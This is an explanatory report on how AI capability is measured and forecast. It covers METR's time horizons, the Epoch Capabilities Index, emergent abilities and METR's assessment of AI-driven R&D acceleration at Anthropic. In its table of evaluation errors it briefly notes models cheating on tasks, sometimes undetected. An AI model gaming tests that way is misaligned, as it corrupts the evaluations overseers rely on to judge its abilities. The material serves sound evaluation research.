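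METR scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness factors" and compared the messier half with the tidier half. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, because those tasks are closest to what software engineers do. He has a point if the question is whether models can replace engineers. But the figure describes models from early 2025 and is out of date for current ones.

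Witkin's other main criticism concerns the *human baseline*, the measured time that people need for the same task. For the 97 tasks that supply most of the graph's data, METR used 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. It found the programmers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin objects that so few people, drawn from one network, can't represent software engineers in general. He also objects that METR paid the programmers $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded slow work and could have inflated the times.

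The sample is certainly small, but the direction in which it biases the result is less clear. Unusually good programmers would finish quickly, which would make the models' time horizons too short. Besides hourly pay, METR gave the fastest person on each task a bonus equal to the full hourly rate for the average time people spent on it. On an eight-hour task this would be worth about eight hours' pay, and with around three competitors the chance of winning it was good. Dawdling for an extra hour would usually have lowered a person's expected pay.

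Witkin's conclusion that we learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark goes too far for comparisons between models. If every human completion time were double its true value, every model's time horizon would be doubled too, and the ratio between any two models would stay the same. But a safety threshold set at a fixed number of hours would still be off by a factor of two, and an error that grew with task length would also distort the comparisons.

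Contamination is a more serious objection to the comparisons. By Witkin's count, about a third of the task families he could identify have public solutions, and nearly two thirds include tasks that models may have seen in training, with or without the solutions. Newer models may have seen more of this material than older ones, so part of their apparent improvement may be memorization.

METR's staff have been at least as blunt about how imprecise the estimates are. They estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. By then, METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot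 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work that needed judgment.

### What developers see in their own work

AI companies can now compare test scores with how well models do the work their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports success rates for such tasks, grouped by how long each would probably take a person. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention by a researcher.

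A November update under the same title from OpenAI (2026) reported that agents succeeded on their own at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that such data contradict the benchmarks. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long in Google's internal data and 16 minutes long in OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure accounts for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer.

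METR had expected some gap of this kind. Its human times come from skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If that accounts for a full factor of ten, a factor of three to four remains unexplained. Part of the remainder may come from Naam's comparison, because he estimates his benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. He uses a rule of thumb about how that score relates to time horizons.

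The choice of 80% also matters. Judging by OpenAI's figures, its agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two hours, about eight times Naam's 16 minutes. Success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so requiring a higher success rate drastically shortens the time horizon. Many of the failures on short tasks may have little to do with length. An agent might lack background knowledge that everyone on the team has, and someone who can supply it would get much more out of the same model.

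OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that part of the rise in success rate may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The rate rises without any change in the model if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, and it can fall while the model improves if they start delegating harder tasks.

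Some evidence from real work, though, suggests that models are more useful than their unaided success rates imply. In an internal survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers also said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. A model that fails half of its two-hour tasks can still be valuable to someone who notices the failures and tries again.

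METR found a larger effect at Anthropic, where it examined internal data for eleven weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Staff told METR that this came mostly from models assisting people and that little of the work was fully autonomous.

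This evidence is weaker than it may seem. METR measured the improvement with an index of easily checked tasks, so the index may overstate the real gain for the same reasons as other benchmarks. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of it to higher spending and other inputs.

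The right comparison for a safety test depends on who would be using the model. If the model acts alone, its unaided success rate is relevant, and benchmarks probably exaggerate what it can do. A criminal using the model could step in whenever it got stuck, as OpenAI's researchers do, so a test of unattended runs may underestimate what the two could achieve together.

### Errors that raise a score and errors that lower it

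Errors that lower a score are the more dangerous ones for an inability argument, since they can make a capable model look harmless. Testers can reduce most of the errors in both groups, but the remedies differ:

| Error | Effect on measured capability | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand unstated details | Too low | Have engineers review failed runs |
| Cheating hides an ability to solve the task honestly | Too low | Close the loophole and rerun |
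| The model works alone, though a user would help it | Too low | Test the model together with a skilled person |
| Tests accept incomplete work | Too high | Review successful runs as well |
| The model remembers or looks up the answer | Too high | Write private tasks and block access to solutions |
| Cheating goes undetected | Too high | Monitor the model's reasoning and actions |
| Tasks are tidier than real work | Too high | Compare with results from real jobs |
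| Human testers are slower than experts in the field | Too high | Time the experts too |

Testers can't count on these errors to cancel out, because they affect different models to different degrees. Suppose an older model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks on its own and passes another 15% by remembering the answers. Its successor can solve 95% on its own, but faulty tests hold its score at 84%. The published scores are 75% and 84%, so a real improvement of 35 points looks like 9 points.

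## Turning many task results into one score

Even with sound tasks and no cheating, a developer has only a long list of results. For example, the model might solve one task in six of eight runs and another in none. To compare the model with a threshold or with its successor, the developer has to reduce this list to one number.

A simple pass or fail on one hard task is useless for forecasting. Suppose a developer worries about models that can do a week's work by themselves, and four successive models fail a test project of that length. The fifth may pass easily or come nowhere near passing. If the developer knew instead that the four models could handle tasks of 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours, it could expect the fifth to handle about eight hours and estimate how many more doublings it would take to reach a 40-hour week.

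Such a forecast needs a score that is continuous and evenly spaced, so that a gain of a given size means the same improvement anywhere on the scale. The percentage of tasks solved is continuous, but it is evenly spaced only if the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty. If half of them take about ten minutes, the score will jump when models become good at ten-minute tasks and then seem to stall, even if the models improve steadily.

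### METR's level score

METR's 2024 protocol dealt with this by sorting tasks into seven levels according to how long they take a person. Each level covers times four times as long as the level below. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a total, L. The horizon in hours is then

H = 4^L / 60.

METR's first example is a model with these results:

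| Level | Time a person needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 minutes | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 to 15 minutes | 0.94 |
| 2 | 15 to 60 minutes | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 hours | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 to 16 hours | 0.10 |
| 5 | 16 to 64 hours | 0 |
| 6 | 64 to 256 hours | 0 |

The success rates add up to L = 3.34, so H is 4^3.34 minutes, or about 103 minutes (1.7 hours). This is above the one-hour limit in METR's cautious rule.

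If a model solves every task in levels 0, 1 and 2 and nothing else, its L is 3 and its H is 64 minutes, which is where level 3 begins. For a model with more mixed results, H is the length at which its failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones.

Each level adds at most one point to L, however many tasks it contains, so METR can add tasks without shifting every model's score. Scoring ten percentage points higher on any level multiplies H by 4^0.1, or about 1.15. But METR assumed rather than showed that a gain of ten percentage points on level 1 represents as much progress as the same gain on level 5. It acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether the score rises smoothly with computing power.

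The sum can also hide an odd pattern of successes and failures. In another of METR's examples, a model's success rate falls slowly from 100% on level 0 to 20% on the month-long tasks of level 6. This model gets a horizon of 2.8 hours, longer than the first model's, even though it fails 30% of level 1 tasks, compared with 6% for the first model. METR advises testers to treat such a score as misleading.

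### The time horizon

METR has since replaced the sum with a fitted curve, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, applied to 170 tasks. They ran each model about eight times on every task and counted each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with partial scores, a run had to match a human level of performance to count as a success. They took the length of a task to be the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) They then fitted this curve to each model's results:

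P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here P is the probability that the model solves a task that takes a person t minutes. The analyst chooses h and b to match the observed results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

On the original suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers are enough to recover b. Rearranging the formula gives

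b = ln(P / (1 − P)) / (log2 h − log2 t).

At 80%, the odds P/(1 − P) are 4, and ln 4 is 1.386. The ratio of 289 to 27 is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, so b is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.405. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, so its value for the same slope is about 0.58.) Each time a task doubles in length, the model's odds of success fall by a factor of e^0.405, or about 1.5.

The same curve then gives the task length for any other success rate:

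| Success rate | Odds | Doublings below 289 minutes | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 3.4 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 7.3 | 1.9 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 11.3 | 7 seconds |

A model with a horizon of nearly five hours would therefore be 95% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes. The last two rows are not measurements, though. Kwa and colleagues did not report 95% horizons because doing so would require far more tasks with almost no errors in them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current estimates, gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon.

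The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is large for other models too. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The gap matters when a plan has many steps that must all succeed.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

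### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon requires somebody to time people on every task. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by estimating how hard the tests are from the models' own results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model m scores

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

on a benchmark b, where C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b is the benchmark's slope. The curve has the same shape as METR's, with ability in place of log2 h and difficulty in place of log2 t. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to hard.

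For example, Ho and colleagues estimated an ability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models share benchmarks with both. The index can therefore continue when a benchmark becomes too easy, because newer, harder ones can replace it.

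The numbers have no natural unit. If the analyst doubled every ability and difficulty and halved every slope, the predicted scores would stay the same. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses a different scale. To make the numbers easier to interpret, they also fitted a formula that converts ability into METR's time horizon:

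time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives a time horizon of about three hours, not far from METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Across the models both groups had measured, ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern. The index also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If a benchmark were split into two similar halves, its questions would count about twice as much. Because all the values are estimated together, a new model's results can also change the scores of older ones. Kwa and colleagues avoided this by setting difficulty in advance, based on how long tasks take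 humans, and fitting each model separately.

*BRIDGE* (2026) combines the two approaches. It estimates task difficulty from models' results, then calibrates those estimates to known human times to predict how long people would need for a new benchmark without timing them.

### How much the analyst's choices matter

In March 2026 METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that it had mistakenly included in its curve fitting. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve usually crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in the worked example predate the correction, so they probably exaggerate the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons.

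Easy tasks can distort the curve in the same way. If a curve predicts a 99.9% success rate on very short tasks and the model manages only 90%, the fitting procedure penalises that curve heavily and chooses a shallower one. METR showed this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

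METR also tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. To compare them, it left out one family of similar tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results on that family. The method that gave all models the same slope b predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours.

The choice of tasks mattered even more. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and leaving out the public ones lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Almost all of the drop came from removing five machine-learning research tasks that the model did unusually well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably genuine.

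These are some of the estimates METR obtained for the same model, with the figure for a common slope worked out from its published percentages:

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12.0 hours |
| One slope for all models | about 8.3 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5.3 hours |

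A developer with a threshold of eight hours could defensibly put this model on either side of it. All these estimates lie within METR's very wide confidence interval, but most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizon, so the official figure is probably towards the high end for a model of this strength. Estimates for weaker models changed less, because the suite contains enough tasks beyond their ability for METR to measure their limits.

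METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Dropping this rule changed the time horizons by less than 10%.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The adjustment for errors in human times is large because those times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacked a valid human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used a time supplied by an expert instead.

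Such errors make the strongest models look better. Some tasks are among those with the longest recorded times only because the people who attempted them were slow, and a model that solves one gets credit for a harder task than it did. To estimate the effect, METR added more error to the times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to what they would be with no error. It considers the result very uncertain and could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60% in the best models' horizons.

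A different bias works in the opposite direction. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, and on many of the longest tasks more than half failed. Kwa and colleagues think the recorded times for these tasks may therefore be too short, which would make the models' horizons too short.

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that their contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in one of METR's software projects than the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer.

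Even a perfect measurement of how long a task takes people may not reflect what makes it hard for a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI systems struggle with some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and quickly finish some work that would take people a very long time. Kwa and colleagues found a small example when they replaced the file names in a search task with meaningless ones and reworded the question. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 improved from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase, failed to find it and guessed.

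Nguyen and Fithian tested whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR's formula assumes. They replaced log2 t with a flexible curve fitted to the data. Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

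Their method also predicted results on held-out tasks somewhat better than METR's formula with a common slope. The improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves. But METR's suite contains no tasks longer than 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond that.

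### Which part of the smoothness comes from the data

The main reason to think the steady rise in these scores is real is that neither method uses a model's release date, so the fitting doesn't force later models to score higher or to improve by a regular amount. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of METR's method, describe the exponential growth as entirely empirical. The ECI also rises steadily, although Ho and colleagues didn't use training computation to calculate it either. Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 in METR's original data, which gives some support for describing each model's ability with a single number.

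The methods themselves add some smoothness, partly because METR tests all models on the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, and the points will shift together instead of scattering. The points can therefore lie much closer to the trend line than their wide error bars would suggest. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon.

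Assuming a straight line between difficulty and log time also hides some unevenness. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat region, several models' horizons between 2 and 15 minutes moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. They also plotted the models' underlying abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's curve may therefore be a good measure of general ability on its tasks, but a less accurate one of how long a task each model could do.

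Graphs of progress usually show only models that set a new record when they came out, so the line can't fall. They also plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, which makes the difference between 9 and 12 hours look small.

Most importantly, the scores are averages, and an average can rise smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. Suppose one of METR's 2024 levels contains 20 tasks, and a new model always solves one that its predecessor never could. L would rise by 0.05 and the horizon by about 7%. If that task were writing a computer worm, the model would have gained a dangerous ability without a visible break in the curve.

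## Whether measured capability grows smoothly

A developer that tested only whether its models could write a computer worm might record 0% for one model and 100% for the next. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether such a jump means the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily without the test detecting it. Developers need to know which if they want to predict what the next model can do from the results of the last few.

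### Jumps in a score without a jump in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition, but performance rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

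Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step is p and the errors are independent, it completes the task with probability p^10. The number of steps it can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p.

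| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing ten steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 |

A tester who gives credit only for finished tasks sees a weak model turn into a reliable one, although its accuracy per step has risen by only 19 points. Even weaker models may seem to have no ability at all. With an accuracy of 0.5 per step, a model finishes about one task in a thousand, so a test with 100 tasks will most likely record no successes.

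Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, the sudden jumps became steady improvement. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring rules produced the jumps, but doubted this explained every case, since some of the jumps they reported were on simple classification tasks that don't involve a chain of steps.

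The reply helps with forecasting, because a developer who scores each step can see a model's accuracy rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and prepare for the day it completes whole tasks. But an attacker who needs all ten steps gains little from a model that reliably gets nine right. The rise in whole-task success from 11% to 90% is therefore a real change in risk, even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly.

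Scoring individual steps can mislead in the other direction, by understating progress. An increase in per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 looks modest on a graph, but the length of task the model can complete half the time grows about tenfold. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, that length roughly doubles each time. The same progress may therefore look like a plateau, a jump or a steady exponential, depending on what the tester plots. The arithmetic is more complicated for real agents because they can notice and fix their mistakes.

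### Predicting task scores from training loss

Developers can predict one number fairly well before they train a model, which is its loss on ordinary text. The loss, L, usually follows a formula such as

L = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of training computation and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. The constants A and α come from smaller training runs. With α = 0.05, for instance, every tenfold increase in computation removes about 11% of the avoidable error. A developer would like to go from the predicted loss to a predicted score on, say, a biology test.

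That second step is much less reliable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that the relationship with scale weakens at each stage of the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score. Much of this weakening comes from changes in the probabilities of the wrong answers. For example, a model might give the right option a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong option 0.35. If a larger model gives the right option 0.40, it answers correctly if that wrong option falls to 0.20, but still fails if the wrong option rises to 0.45. To predict the score, a developer has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, and the loss contains little information about that.

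In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing results and found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the others it was noisy, jumped, got worse with scale or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless choices, such as which text the researchers used to measure the loss, could change the result.

Fine-tuning partly solves the problem. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that training a small model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. By tracking how that scale changed with the amount of fine-tuning data, they could in some cases predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. METR's 2024 protocol allowed for the same fourfold increase. However, the method requires training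 data for the task, which is hard to get for dangerous tasks.

These studies mostly concern models soon after their initial training on text. Frontier developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, which further weakens the link between loss and ability. Forecasters therefore tend to extrapolate from past models' combined test scores, which follow a more regular trend than scores on most single tests.

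### The record since 2019

METR's original time-horizon data showed the frontier doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, it recalculated the trend over three periods:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, expanded suite | Growth per year, expanded suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
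| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row uses the old estimates for the three earliest models, which METR did not retest. On both suites, the doubling times shorten as the starting date moves forward. If time horizons had followed a single exponential, the doubling times in each column would agree apart from noise. A developer who plans for a year of growth at the long-run rate would expect horizons to grow by a factor of 3.6, but at the rate since 2024 they would grow by a factor of 17.

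Some of the change comes from the tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and used estimates for the rest.

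An error in one model's horizon affects the trend less than it affects the estimate for that model. METR's March 2026 correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table. Errors would have to grow steadily over time to change the doubling time much.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising faster at around the same time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with roughly 8 before, an increase of about 90%. Growth has been fairly steady since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

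AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that the newest models were above the earlier trend, but its tasks were too short to show by how much.

The most dramatic rise in scores is on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of 43, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The number of problems differs because Epoch updated FrontierMath in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of all its problems.

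The correction explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the sound ones. The shape of the scoring curve explains more. Under the formula behind the ECI, a model whose ability rose by the same amount every month from July 2025 to September 2026 would have scored 5, 22, 59, 89 and 98% at intervals of three and a half months. Despite this steady improvement, its score would have risen by 37 points in one period and 9 in another. When a benchmark's problems are of similar difficulty, scores stay near zero for a long time, then rise quickly to near 100%, and they show little about progress before or after that rise.

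### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of these series rely on models that the public can use or at least knows about. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew on unreleased models. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether something would soon stop it.

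Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR carried out the work. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. The team interviewed about 15 members of staff. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, METR also saw:

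- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks;
- historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models;
- records of staff numbers, training computation and spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys about how much AI helps each team.

Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models and internal systems. METR was therefore largely analysing scores that Anthropic had produced, so its conclusions depend on how well Anthropic had elicited each model's abilities.

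The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall estimate of a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3, also drew on other evidence. It applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. In *Anthropic is rapidly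 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani also mention disagreements within METR's team.

The public can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR was allowed to disclose the cuts and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the decision. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of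 METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

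The imprecision matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at almost exactly this point. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

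Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

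### One jump or a steeper line

Before METR's assessment, Anthropic's scores could be read as a single jump, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. Anthropic had fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above it. Mythos was the first of a new and larger family of models, so its size might have explained its high score.

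One model above the line can't show whether capability jumped once or began growing faster. Suppose that growth had increased to 1.9 times the old rate, or about 26 points a year, in October 2025. A new model would then have been 5.8 points above the old line after five or six months, in the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared. A single jump of about 6 points would have put that model at much the same score. By October 2026, new models would still be about 6 points above the old line after a single jump, but about 12 points above it if growth had sped up.

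METR could look at those later models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that Anthropic had not released, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, the internal scores make it hard to argue that progress jumped at Mythos and then returned to its old rate, although someone who saw only the public models could still argue this. Adding the internal scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

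Measured capability may have both jumped and started growing faster. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways, for example with only the largest family of models at each date. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fit the points quite well, but there are too few models to distinguish this from growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate with no jump. The two versions give similar predictions for the next few months but would differ considerably over several years.

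Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying model. At the new rate of about 29 points a year, that gap equals three weeks of progress. The gap is larger when a company uses a new model internally for months before releasing anything comparable. An outside forecaster using only release dates may then not notice a change of pace until long after it began.

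### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, but it confidently rules out faster growth in computing power as a cause. Rodriguez discusses some other possible causes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think they could explain why it had continued. The public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

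The staff surveys point the same way, although they are weak evidence. In informal polls, people who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People can badly misjudge such effects. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

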